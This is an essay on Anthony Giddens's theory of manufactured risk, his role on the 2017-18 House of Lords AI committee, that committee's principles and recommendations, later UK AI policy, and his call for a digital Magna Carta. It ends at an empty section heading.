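# Anthony Giddens on a digital Magna Carta and the Lords AI inquiry

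## Anthony Giddens and his theory of risk

Anthony Giddens (born 1938) is an English sociologist and a Labour member of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament. He became known for his theory of how societies hold together, then wrote about modernity and risk, and in the 2010s turned to what he calls the digital revolution. He sat on the Lords committee that examined artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018, and soon afterwards published an essay calling for a Magna Carta for the digital age. By then he had been writing about technology and danger for almost thirty years, focusing mostly on nuclear weapons, food scares and climate change.

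### Career

His best-known theoretical work is structuration theory, which he set out most fully in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). Sociologists had long argued over whether social structures shape individuals or individuals make the structures, and Giddens answered that neither exists without the other. For example, grammar limits what a speaker can say and still make sense, but it also makes speech possible, and it survives and slowly changes only because people keep speaking.

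In the 1990s he turned to modernity in *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990) and *Modernity and Self-Identity* (1991). He directed the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1997 to 2003, and became a public figure in that period through *The Third Way* (1998), a book about the future of the centre-left. In the interview *The Second Globalization Debate*, Giddens (2000) called the two dominant post-war philosophies half theories. He said faith in the managing state was good on social justice but poor on competition, and faith in markets was the reverse. The Third Way was his attempt to combine the strengths of both. Journalists often called him Tony Blair's guru, though Giddens says he never held any advisory post.

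Giddens entered the Lords on 29 June 2004, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Lord Giddens*. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists Digital Skills as his first committee, from June 2014 to February 2015, so his parliamentary work on digital technology started three years before the AI committee. After the AI committee, he served on two sub-committees on European Union affairs, on the Communications and Digital Committee for four weeks in early 2021, and on the Environment and Climate Change Committee for a year, until January 2025.

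### External and manufactured risk

Giddens thinks that people in the Middle Ages had no notion of risk, although their lives were hazardous, because they took dangers as given, either sent by God or simply part of the world. In *Risk and Responsibility* (1999), the text of a lecture at the LSE in May 1998, he ties the idea of risk to the ambition to control the future. Western explorers were the first to use the word, for voyages into unknown waters, and people later applied it to the unknown future as well. By a "risk society" he means one preoccupied with the future, which is not necessarily more dangerous than earlier societies.

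He then divides risk into two kinds. External risks, such as floods and bad harvests, come from outside and hit individuals unexpectedly, but they occur often enough across a whole population to make the total predictable. Private insurance companies built their business on such risks. Giddens argues that the founders of the welfare state based it on the same kind of risk, treating sickness, disablement and unemployment as accidents of fate to insure against collectively.

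Giddens's example of a calculable risk is driving. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers and knows from its records that about 2,000 of them crash each year, at an average cost of £3,000. It can expect claims of about £6 million a year, or £60 a driver, without knowing who will crash. The estimate works because next year's roads and drivers will be much like last year's.

Manufactured risk is the kind that human development itself creates, above all through science and technology. For these risks, as Giddens puts it, "history provides us with very little previous experience." His main example is BSE, or mad cow disease, which spread through British cattle in the 1980s and 1990s. Try the insurer's sum for people who had eaten British beef. Nobody had records of earlier outbreaks from which to take a rate. The illness might need ten or fifteen years to show itself, or longer, so a year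 with few cases proved very little. When Giddens gave his lecture he still thought it possible that humans would turn out not to be affected at all. (People did die, of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, though in far smaller numbers than the worst forecasts.)

In the 1999 Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series of radio talks, Giddens said that people had, very recently in historical terms, "started worrying less about what nature can do to us" and more about what they have done to nature.

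The definition of manufactured risk combines two tests, where a danger comes from and whether anyone can calculate it, and a danger can meet one without meeting the other. Cars are man-made, for example, but insurers can easily price the risk of car accidents. Giddens's argument depends mainly on whether a risk can be calculated, so a reader who takes "manufactured" to mean only "man-made" will miss his point.

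### Why past frequencies fail and experts disagree

Giddens thinks the past is a poor guide to risk, most obviously because some risks are new. Harm can also take a long time to show. Doctors once recommended smoking as a way to relax, and decades passed before anyone understood the damage it did. People also change their environment and way of life almost constantly, so even a long run of data may describe conditions that no longer exist.

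The largest dangers are the hardest to assess. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) pointed out that nobody can show that nuclear deterrence works. The most anyone can say is that there has been no nuclear war so far, and the only conclusive test would be the war itself. He thought that, in general, the greater the threat to human life, the more completely our idea of it rests on events that have not happened. In the book he used the term "created environment" where he used "manufactured risk" in the later lecture, and he compared modernity to a juggernaut, a runaway engine that humanity can steer to some extent but never fully control.

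People constantly rely on what Giddens calls "expert systems", the bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise modern surroundings (the term is unrelated to the AI programs of the same name). He climbs his own stairs without fear, for example, although he knows little about how architects and builders calculate a load. He defines this trust as confidence in a person or system that rests partly on faith, since the person trusting cannot check the knowledge himself. The faith is reasonable because houses usually stay up. It weakens when lay people learn that experts have hidden a danger, and more so when they learn that the experts had not seen the danger either.

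Experts often reach conflicting conclusions about manufactured risks. Giddens uses the example of cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, which he takes from the writer James Bellini. The US Food and Drug Administration classed it as safe. Then researchers found that rats given large doses were prone to certain cancers, and officials banned it from food. In 1984 a committee of the same agency decided that cyclamate did not cause cancer after all. A year later the National Academy of Sciences concluded that it was unsafe in combination with saccharin but probably harmless alone. These reversals don't imply that anyone was incompetent or corrupt. Scientists revise their claims as evidence comes in, and Giddens, following the philosopher Karl Popper, regards that as the normal condition of science. When change was slower, the revisions stayed mostly inside the laboratory. Now shoppers and ministers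 have to act before scientists agree, which might take another ten years of research.

Giddens holds that nobody can describe a risk without a value judgment about what is worth protecting, so when two risks call for conflicting responses, the choice between them is political and better measurement can't settle it.

### Scaremongering and cover-up

This leaves a government in an awkward position. If ministers take a risk seriously, they have to warn about it loudly, because people will not otherwise change their behaviour. But if they warn about AIDS, people change their sexual behaviour, and the disease spreads less than predicted, the public will ask why the government frightened everyone. The warning may have been what saved them, but afterwards they cannot tell whether it worked or was never needed.

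Reassuring the public is no safer, because if harm follows, people conclude that there was a cover-up. The Conservative government said that British beef carried no risk, and a minister, John Gummer, got his children to eat hamburgers on television. Giddens calls this a serious mistake and adds that Blair nearly repeated it when he seemed to say that genetically modified food was known to be safe. The error in both cases was to claim knowledge that nobody had.

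Giddens offers a way to soften the dilemma but not to escape it. He wanted early public debate about new technologies, before a scandal, and complained in 1998 that Britain had no institutions for monitoring technological change, which remained "completely outside the democratic system." He was lukewarm about the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities should act against a possible harm before the science is settled. He argued that because nobody can weigh an innovation's benefits and dangers beforehand, boldness will quite often be the better choice. But he liked one version of the principle, which requires a firm to think through a product's whole life before selling it.

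### Beck, and an objection

The phrase "risk society" comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who published a book under that title in 1986. Giddens openly borrows it, along with Beck's "organised irresponsibility", in which people and organisations clearly cause a risk but nobody is held to account for it. The two men agree on so much that their differences are easy to overlook.

Beck pays more attention to power than Giddens does. In *Living in the world risk society*, Beck (2006) calls the definition of risk "a power game", in which strong governments and companies decide what counts as dangerous, keep their own exposure low and push the danger on to others. Giddens knows that the poor carry more risk than the rich, but he writes mainly about knowledge and trust. They also see different benefits in risk. Beck hopes that shared fear of catastrophe will push people to cooperate across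 borders. Giddens sees risk-taking itself as productive, as it is for an investor or a scientist, and he complained that writers on environmental danger and writers on finance never read one another. He wanted a welfare state that would both protect people and help them take chances, such as leaving benefits for a job. *Who is less responsible*, a book review in Times Higher Education, found him "strangely confident" that people can plan well for a future they know to be uncertain, and the complaint seems fair.

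A more serious objection to both Beck and Giddens is that people in rich countries are much safer from accidents, violence and sickness than their ancestors were, so the risk society may only be a comfortable society with an anxious press. Beck raises this objection himself and replies that it confuses risk with catastrophe. Risk is the anticipation of catastrophe, and people who expect disaster will feel compelled to act, however safe they may be by some objective measure. Giddens could add that a good safety record mostly reflects the old, countable dangers and is little evidence about the new ones.

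The reply works as sociology, since it explains why governments spend so much time on hazards that may never arrive. It is weaker as a guide to action because, if anticipation is what matters, the theory gives no way to tell a well-founded fear from a baseless one. Yet Giddens wants to say that some dangers, including nuclear war, are real.

### The digital revolution

In a series of lectures on digital technology from 2015, Giddens consistently defined the digital revolution as the increasingly complex integration of the internet, supercomputers and robotics, with supercomputers in the prime role. This wording comes from LSE's *Sociology and the Digital Revolution*, the announcement of his lecture there in November 2015. It appears almost unchanged in Hertie School's *Into the digital age*, for the lecture that opened the Berlin school's academic year. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Understanding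 Debate* (2017) records him repeating the point in the Lords that September, when he said the revolution "is all three of these" rather than any one of them. His example was medicine. Because genetics is information and supercomputers process information, he expected great advances where the two meet.

He also called it a "fundamental mistake" to put all this in a separate category called "tech". The changes reach from personal life to the global economy, he said, so sociologists have to trace them through everything they study. An older reason appears in his 2000 interview, where he insisted that technology does not drive itself or move in a straight line. His example was Herbert Asquith, who as prime minister in 1915 was in love with a friend of his daughter's and wrote to her several times a day. London then had eight postal deliveries a day, so the pair could carry on something very like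 an e-mail romance, which the post of 2000 could not have supported. A technology's effects on people depend on the institutions and habits around it, which a specialist in the technology alone will not see.

In the lectures, Giddens also gave his old theory of risk a new label, the "high opportunity, high risk society". He told Kunushevci (2017) in an interview that it is almost impossible in such a society to know in advance how the opportunities and the risks will balance. New risks, he said, have "no past time series to go on", which repeats his 1998 argument in nearly the same terms. Canterbury Christ Church University's *Anthony Giddens* reports a lecture in which he concluded that we do not have enough information to be either optimists or pessimists. At a retreat for LSE sociologists in February 2015, he said more dramatically that the century hangs between Armageddon and immortality,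 and Denaro (2015) took the line for her title, *Suspended between Armageddon and Immortality?*

Giddens applied the pairing of opportunity and risk to digital technology. Denaro reports that he cited a study in which supercomputers and robotics could put nearly half the labour force out of work, and in 2017 he described the digital revolution to the Lords as a mixture of opportunities and threats. But the dangers he listed in his more general lectures were mostly older ones. At Canterbury they included nuclear war, pandemics and terrorism, while he counted robotics and supercomputers among the opportunities. At Durham, where he said the world had moved "off the edge of history", the dangers listed in Global Policy were population growth, pandemics, nuclear conflict and climate change. In his speeches on AI he talks of risks and opportunities, but apparently never uses the term "manufactured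 risk".

Calling AI a manufactured risk is therefore an interpretation of Giddens, but an easy one to defend. People make these systems, experts disagree about them, and a minister who warns or reassures the public about them faces the same two accusations as ministers did over beef. The term fits driverless car accidents less well than some other harms, because the cars repeat the same kind of journey and insurers can eventually use the records to price the risk. They have no such records for a machine that matches human intelligence across most tasks. Giddens had complained that Britain had no institutions for monitoring technological change. Nineteen years later, he joined a parliamentary committee with roughly that job for AI.

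## The Lords AI inquiry, its report and what governments did with it

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. A select committee takes evidence and makes recommendations but cannot legislate. This one had thirteen members under a Liberal Democrat chairman, Lord Clement-Jones. Besides Giddens, they included the science writer Viscount Ridley, the film producer Lord Puttnam and the Bishop of Oxford. None was an AI researcher, so the company ASI Data Science taught them how to program a neural network, a type of software that learns patterns from examples.

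The committee's *Call for evidence* (2017) asked the public eleven questions on 19 July and allowed seven weeks for answers. One was about the "data-based monopolies" of some large corporations, and another asked whether and how the government should regulate AI. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) records 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses, who gave evidence over 22 sessions between October and December 2017. (Clement-Jones later spoke of "some 225" submissions.) Members also visited DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google. They agreed their report on 13 March 2018 and published it on 16 April.

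### What Giddens asked

The transcripts in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* show that members worked from a shared list of questions. Giddens told one pair of witnesses that he would amend the question he "was delegated to ask". The wording of a question is therefore weak evidence of the views of the member who asked it. Giddens's additions and interruptions are better evidence of his own views, and several concerned democracy and the power of large companies.

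Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and Chris Hankin of Imperial College London gave evidence on 28 November 2017. Giddens asked whether only state-sponsored hackers could use AI in cyberattacks, or whether such attacks would soon spread. Briers expected states to have these weapons first and a wider group to have them in ten years, because earlier kinds of attack had spread that way. Hankin said that states and organised criminals were already using similar methods. He added that attackers would need little expertise, because common programming languages come with ready-made machine learning functions that people can use without understanding them deeply.

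Less than eight years later, in August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations.

Giddens also asked about chatbots and algorithms that he said had "intruded very deeply into the political process." Briers called this a serious problem that needed more research. Hankin agreed, but said it might be beyond what he had prepared for. Giddens suggested that the solutions would have to be partly technical, since politics alone could not supply them. The witnesses offered no technical solution, and Hankin talked instead about getting better messages heard above the noise.

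Giddens had raised the same worry more forcefully on 31 October, in a session on data. He asked how to prevent large corporations from monopolising data, and cited that day's news that 126 million Facebook users had seen material from Russian sites. The Register's *Competition law could help solve data-slurping monopolies, peers told* (2017) reported the remark. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, replied that her powers did not cover the problem. A company that obeys the law on personal data can still buy a rival to exploit the rival's data, she said, and only the competition authorities could examine that. Sandra Wachter, a lawyer at Oxford, hoped that people's new right to move their data between companies would help smaller competitors.

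Mercedes Bunz of the University of Westminster thought the contest in language processing was nearly over because Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM were too far ahead to catch. She did not name OpenAI or Anthropic, which now make some of the strongest language models. But she was partly right, since both came to rely on large technology companies for money and computing power.

Giddens thought all this was too calm. He said the platforms "claim to be neutral but are plainly not neutral in their impact", and that nobody monitored them the way authorities monitor traditional publishers. He also said that a discussion confined to Britain could not deal with global corporations.

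His other interventions ranged widely:

- In the first session, on 10 October, he asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientists Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge how people like him could work with people like them. Clement-Jones, short of time, replaced this with a request for their main recommendations. "That was not my question, though," Giddens said. He also questioned them about general AI, an exchange that belongs with his later speeches on machine intelligence.
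- On 7 November he asked Citizens Advice and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about children, who "are not the same as other consumers". Colin Griffiths of Citizens Advice said that adults who use a digital service themselves are often much more worried when asked whether they would let their child use it.
- When a doctor, Hugh Harvey, wanted medical AI trained on British patients, Giddens objected that it would surely be better to use global data. Harvey answered that a system built in India would wrongly diagnose many people in Britain with tuberculosis, because the disease is much more common there.
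- He asked Alan Bernstein, head of the Canadian research institute CIFAR, whether any strategy could protect Canada from American takeovers and the loss of its researchers. Bernstein pointed to a public fund of 125 million Canadian dollars, intended partly to keep talent at home.

Two ministers, Matt Hancock and Lord Henley, gave evidence on 12 December. Giddens asked them not to rely on the assurance that new jobs had always appeared in the past. Agriculture had shrunk from 60% of the workforce to 1%, he said, and manufacturing from 40% to 8% or 9%, so if machines took over service work, it was not obvious where people would go next. Henley mentioned the ostlers who lost their work when the car arrived, and suggested sending Giddens an industry review that forecast a net gain in jobs. Hancock gave a better answer, arguing that the right policy, training people and encouraging new kinds of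 work, was the same whether or not this time was different. His argument holds if enough new work appears, which Giddens had questioned.

This evidence is not enough to attribute any passage of the report to Giddens. All thirteen committee members were responsible for it, the call for evidence had raised data monopolies before he spoke, and Clement-Jones later praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity".

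### The five principles

The committee proposed an AI code, a set of principles for every sector, which it hoped other countries would adopt too. UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) lists five principles, which in substance are:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
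3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen should have a right to an education that helps them to flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The appeal to the common good sets a purpose but does not specify who decides whether a system serves it. The appeal resembles Bostrom's earlier statement to the committee that AI should benefit all of humanity, not just one corporation or nation.

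Intelligibility is the most demanding idea in the code. The committee distinguished technical transparency, the ability to inspect how a system works, from explainability, the system's ability to give reasons for a decision. If a bank used a neural network to refuse a loan, the customer would learn nothing from seeing the network's millions of internal numbers. An explanation that her income was too low for the sum would be useful, provided it was the real reason. The committee thought full transparency might be impossible for some systems and usually preferred explainability. But it held that nobody should deploy a system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could explain its decisions fully, even if this meant delaying its use. Fairness refers mainly to bias, since a system trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices in them.

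The privacy principle mentions families and communities, so it goes further than data protection law, which mostly gives rights to individuals. One person's genetic record, for example, also reveals something about their siblings. The right to education places a duty on the state but none on the companies that build AI.

The ban on giving AI "autonomous" power to hurt, destroy or deceive does not clearly cover a soldier who aims a weapon with AI or a fraudster who writes e-mails with it, because a human still makes the decision. Even this narrower ban depended on how "autonomous" was defined. The Ministry of Defence counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and Ridley told ministers this test was so strict that it would exclude almost any weapon in the foreseeable future.

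Giddens restated the principles in his own words in the essay that followed.

### Recommendations, and why there was no AI law among them

The report made 74 recommendations. On data monopolies, the committee wanted the government and the CMA to review how big technology companies used data, without waiting for complaints. It supported data trusts, arrangements for sharing data on agreed terms, which Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti had already proposed in a review for the government. The committee went further than their review by pointing out that the people whose data went into a trust would have no say in it. It proposed consulting them regularly or appointing representatives to speak for them.

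The committee also wanted companies to tell consumers when they used AI for significant or sensitive decisions. It left the method to industry, working voluntarily through a planned AI Council. This was optimistic, as in the same report the committee called an earlier voluntary scheme largely ineffective. That scheme, AdChoices, marks targeted advertisements with a small blue triangle. Will Hayter of the CMA told the committee that he had learned of such a triangle only through his job.

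Witnesses disagreed about whether existing liability law was adequate when an AI system made a harmful mistake, so the committee asked the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, to clarify it. The committee expected that people would need to retrain throughout their lives and called for significant public spending on skills. It also wanted Britain to convene a global summit to establish international norms for designing, developing, regulating and deploying AI.

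The committee judged a law specifically about AI "not appropriate at this stage". It argued that existing regulators knew their own sectors and needed enough money and powers to deal with AI there. Most of the evidence supported this view. Wooldridge opposed a general AI law and preferred to look at particular areas such as health care. Ridley compared AI to electricity, a technology found everywhere, rather than to the fertility industry, which has its own regulator. Hayter described two firms that had used an algorithm to fix the price of posters on Amazon. Investigators found the e-mails in which they had agreed to do so, and the ordinary law against price-fixing was sufficient.

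This was a reasonable position for the AI of 2018. Unless it stated otherwise, the committee used "AI" to mean narrow systems built for particular tasks, and it believed there had been little or no progress towards general AI. The medical regulator is clearly responsible for a program that reads X-rays, but no particular regulator is responsible for a model that answers medical questions, drafts contracts and writes software. Such models became common within five years. The committee did think its principles could underpin regulation later, and it warned that regulators might have to prohibit opaque systems in sensitive areas.

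### The government's replies, 2018 to 2021

Two ministers, Gyimah and James (2018), sent the government's reply on 27 June and called the report timely and well-informed. *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) was friendly but committed ministers to little. They would consider how data trusts might represent the people concerned. They would discuss notifying consumers with the AI Council, and until then each business could decide for itself. They openly disagreed with the committee on intelligibility, arguing that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development and that transparency was sometimes prohibitively difficult in deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress.

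The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018 (House of Lords, 2018). Clement-Jones opened the debate and gave the government a "mixed scorecard". He was pleased with its work on an ethics centre, data portability and retraining, but found the Department for Education defensive about skills and the Ministry of Defence's definition of autonomous weapons "deeply worrying". Several speakers raised the news that Google was absorbing DeepMind's health business. Lord Hollick recalled that members had heard on their visit that Google had undertaken to keep the business within DeepMind. Giddens (2018) also discussed DeepMind in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*.

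Speaking for the government, Henley (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, guessed that its response had earned "five or six out of 10". He warned against regulating too early, citing the rule that a man carrying a red flag had to walk in front of motor cars, which governments "rapidly realised" did not work. But Parliament, which made the rule in 1865 for steam-driven road vehicles, did not free light motor cars from the need for a walking attendant until 1896. The car industry survived Parliament's later requirements for driving licences, compulsory insurance and driving tests.

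Much of what Clement-Jones counted as progress was under way before the committee reported. The Conservatives had promised a data ethics body in their 2017 manifesto, and in December of that year Hancock told the committee that the body already had funding. Hall and Pesenti had proposed the AI Council. The committee probably still helped to keep these projects moving.

A special committee like this one ceases to exist once it has reported, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, followed up with *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* in December 2020. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes response to House of Lords Liaison Committee Report*, the committee wanted better coordination of AI policy across government. It also thought the time for defining AI ethics had passed and ministers should now put them into practice. In the UK Government's *Government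 Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 22 February, ministers accepted the warning about complacency and noted that the AI Council's plan echoed it.

### From the AI code to a missing AI bill

No government has adopted the committee's code. In March 2023, the UK government published five principles of its own in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*: safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply these in their own sectors, at first without any new legal duty to do so.

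The white paper's design is very close to the committee's, with the same number of principles, but the contents match only in part. The white paper had no principle on education and no ban on autonomous power to deceive. It also drew on principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed in 2019, and by then dozens of bodies had published similar lists. The committee may have influenced the white paper, but the resemblance alone does not prove it.

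Labour came to power in July 2024 and promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by the start of 2026. Lord Holmes, who had sat on the committee, introduced his own bill in November 2023 to create an AI authority, although the committee had seen no need for a new regulator. The Lords passed it, but it fell with the 2024 election, and he introduced it again in March 2025. Bills like this rarely become law without government support.

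Parliament has legislated on some narrower questions. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives. This settles the liability question for one kind of AI. The Act came out of work by the Law Commission, which ministers had already requested in March 2018, a month before the committee published its report.

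### Competition law

Hollick asked the CMA in 2017 whether dominant companies such as Google would stifle British AI. Hayter replied that size was not necessarily a problem and that the authority could act if a company abused its position. Under that approach, a regulator must prove harm, often years after a smaller rival has left the market.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed this. Since January 2025 the CMA has been able to designate a very large company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity if its market power there is substantial and entrenched. It can then set rules for the company's conduct without first proving an abuse, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and then Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered Google's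 AI-written summaries but not its Gemini assistant.

The Act goes much further than the review the committee asked for, and it deals directly with the monopolies that worried Giddens. It grew mainly out of other work, including a 2019 Treasury review led by the economist Jason Furman, which recommended a new digital competition regime, and a large CMA study of online platforms completed in 2020. The Lords committee raised the issue early, but so did many others. The Act regulates market power in general and has few provisions on data held for training AI, so a company could hold a valuable store of data and still escape designation.

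### The summits

Britain held its global summit in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, as did the European Union. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced the meeting that June, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made advanced AI an urgent political subject. Those releases explain the summit's timing far better than a recommendation made five years earlier.

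The Lords committee had written that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligence. The focus had also shifted by the time of the Bletchley declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and public benefit, and Britain and the United States refused to sign its final statement. India hosted a summit in February 2026. The summits are now held regularly, as the committee might have hoped, but the norms it wanted them to establish are still voluntary.

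## The call for a digital Magna Carta

In early May 2018, about two weeks after the Lords committee published its report, Giddens wrote an essay for The WorldPost, a publication that The Washington Post ran with the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. The institute lists him as a former member of The WorldPost's advisory council. The essay is under a thousand words long and mostly describes the committee's work, but the comparison with Magna Carta is Giddens's own, and in several places he asks for more than the committee did.

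### Companies as kings

England adopted Magna Carta in 1215 to stop kings from abusing their power. Giddens argues that the big technology companies are the new kings, so they need a charter too. He does not explain in English what makes a company like a king, but an Italian version, Creatori di Futuro's *Una Magna Carta per l'era digitale*, calls the people whose data the companies collect their "subjects". Presumably the companies resemble King John in taking something valuable from people who had no say in the terms.

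Giddens then divides the history of AI into three phases. Governments and universities dominated the first, from Alan Turing's wartime work on computing to the late 1980s. Silicon Valley dominated the second, with its motto "move fast and break things". In the third, which he thought was just beginning, the state and the wider public must become involved again. In the Italian version, the second phase begins with the collapse of the Soviet bloc in 1989, when governments everywhere left market forces alone. This date helps his argument because it presents the companies' freedom as the result of a political choice, which politicians can reverse.

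This history is rough. IBM did important AI research in the 1950s, and public funding continued in the second phase. The Pentagon's research agency ran the driverless car races of 2004 and 2005, and the neural network that set off the current boom in 2012 came from the University of Toronto. The third phase is more a demand than a description. Another WorldPost article, Noema's *The 'techlash' is shaping the next phase of the digital revolution*, describes technological revolutions in nearly the same way, with a breakthrough, a reaction to abuses and then a new governing order, but adds "let's hope". Governments have taken more interest in AI since 2018, but companies still build nearly all the leading models, and Giddens said in 2023 that start-ups now drive much of the innovation.

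Giddens argued that the state should return because of the harms of digital technology, which took time to surface, while benefits such as online shopping and the analysis of genetic data were obvious early. He thought the worst harm was to democracy, because online movements had come to challenge or even displace mainstream parties.

This is the weakest step in the essay. A new party's victory hurts the old party, but voters are entitled to change parties. Giddens's example of Russia using fake news as a weapon is better, though the effect is uncertain. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) studied about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 election and found no meaningful link between seeing posts from Russian accounts and changes in people's opinions or votes. The case for a charter doesn't depend on proving such an effect, however. If a few companies control the places where people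 argue about politics, that is a reason to limit their power even if nobody has yet used it to swing an election.

### How Giddens changed the committee's principles

The charter has five elements. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, respect privacy, be grounded in far-reaching changes to education, and never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. These follow the five principles of the committee's AI code, but Giddens substantially changed two of them.

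For the committee, intelligibility concerned how an AI system reaches its decisions. Giddens explains it as users being able to understand easily how their personal data will be used. An employer that screens job applications with AI could satisfy Giddens's version with a plain-English notice telling applicants that software will read their CVs and that the company will delete them after six months. A rejected applicant would still not know why she was rejected. The committee's version would entitle her to reasons, which might show that the system had picked up the prejudices of past interviewers, as the committee feared.

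Giddens's wording is close to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which took effect later that month. The GDPR required companies to explain their use of personal data in clear and intelligible language, so his version added little to the law. It has one advantage over the committee's version, because it covers people whose messages or photographs a company uses to train AI, even if no system ever makes a decision about them. The Italian version mentions intelligibility without explaining it this way, so Giddens may not have deliberately disagreed with the committee.

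On education, the committee gave every citizen a right to the schooling or training they need to flourish alongside AI. Giddens instead called for reform of teaching so that students learn digital skills and "a critical perspective online". The critical perspective is a useful addition, given his worries about fake news. But his version leaves reform to ministers, without a right that citizens can demand the state honour. It also does not mention older workers who need to retrain, and it is strange to remove a right from a charter meant to protect citizens' rights.

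Some readers mistook Giddens's wording for the committee's. Introducing the essay to WorldPost readers in *Artificial intelligence will sharpen the East-West divide*, Gardels said that the Lords had called for a "global charter to govern the digital age". The committee had proposed a code for organisations that develop or use AI, although it hoped other countries would adopt it. Five years later, in *The charter for AI* (2023), the sociologist Mark Carrigan copied out Giddens's five elements, including the explanation about personal data, as a House of Lords initiative.

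A larger problem is that none of Giddens's five elements limits a company's size, its purchases of rivals or its control of data, even though he begins with the complaint that companies have too much power. A company could follow all five and still become more powerful. He deals with corporate power only in the policies he lists afterwards.

### Data monopolies, the NHS and a summit

Giddens says that the committee called for "radical intervention" to help break down digital corporations' data monopoly. That phrase overstates the committee's recommendation, which was for the government and the competition authority to review the matter. The committee also made several practical proposals for sharing data.

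Some witnesses had told the committee there was no monopoly to break. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, pointed out that a customer who gives her data to one company can give the same data to another. The Confederation of British Industry added that raw data has little value without the expertise to use it. These points are true of a single customer's address, but much less true of the record of what billions of people have searched for and clicked on, which a new search engine can't obtain by asking. The committee reported that people in the industry call such collections "data moats" because they keep competitors out.

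Giddens was more specific about data trusts. He wanted citizens to be both directly represented and consulted, whereas the committee would have accepted either one. His main example was the National Health Service (NHS), which has to reconcile patients' privacy with the use of their records in research.

Suppose a company wants a million chest scans to train a diagnostic system. Under a data trust, the overseers, including patients, would decide what the company could use the scans for, how to remove names and what the NHS would get in return. The entrepreneur Mike Lynch warned the committee that the NHS might give away unique data and then have to buy the resulting product at whatever price the company chose. He suggested a contract that guaranteed the NHS the best price offered to any customer.

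Data trusts have not become common. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested the idea in 2019 on wildlife crime, food waste and services in the London borough of Greenwich, but not on patient records. In 2023 NHS England hired a group led by the American company Palantir to connect its data, under an ordinary contract worth £330 million over seven years.

Finally, Giddens wanted an urgent world summit of political leaders to agree a common ethical framework for AI. The committee had asked for a summit in London by the end of 2019, with companies, academics and civil society attending on as equal a footing as possible. His version gives governments the leading part, which fits his view that the state must return. (Britain eventually held its summit in 2023.)

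### What happened to the charter of 1215

King John agreed to Magna Carta, a peace treaty with rebel barons, at Runnymede on 15 June 1215. According to Wikipedia's *Magna Carta*, it promised to protect the church's rights, shield barons from illegal imprisonment, provide swift justice and limit payments to the Crown. John granted its liberties to "all the free men of our kingdom", in The Magna Carta Project's translation. A large part of the population was unfree and gained much less.

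The barons did not trust King John, so they included a way to force him to comply. They would choose twenty-five barons to watch over the charter. If the king or his officials broke it, four of the twenty-five would tell him and ask him to put things right. If he did not do so within forty days, the whole group could seize his castles, lands and goods, with the help of anyone in the kingdom, until he did. They could not harm John himself, his queen or his children.

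The arrangement lasted about ten weeks. Neither side kept its promises, Pope Innocent III annulled the charter in August at John's request, and civil war followed. John died in October 1216. The regents for his nine-year-old son, Henry III, reissued the charter that November to win back the barons, but left out the council of twenty-five. Henry issued a definitive version in 1225 in return for a tax. Edward I confirmed it in 1297, and a few of its clauses are still law.

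The version of Magna Carta with real enforcement collapsed within months. A later version survived without enforcers of its own, partly because kings kept needing money and their subjects could ask them to confirm the charter before agreeing to pay.

The comparison between King John and technology companies is imperfect, because John was the state and no court in England could overrule him, whereas governments can already fine Google, tax it, block its purchases or break it up. Governments still face serious obstacles. Where the law does not restrain such companies, it is usually because governments have not passed the necessary laws, cannot afford to enforce them, or fear losing investment.

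Magna Carta also limited government, whereas Giddens wanted government to do more. *Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age*, an American manifesto of 1994, had used the same image for the opposite purpose. In a passage collected by Elon University, it credited the country's success in computing to competition so fast that government could hardly have controlled it. The World Economic Forum's *To live in harmony with AI we must create a modern Magna* (2017) had already applied the image to AI eight months before Giddens's essay.

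### Who would enforce Giddens's charter?

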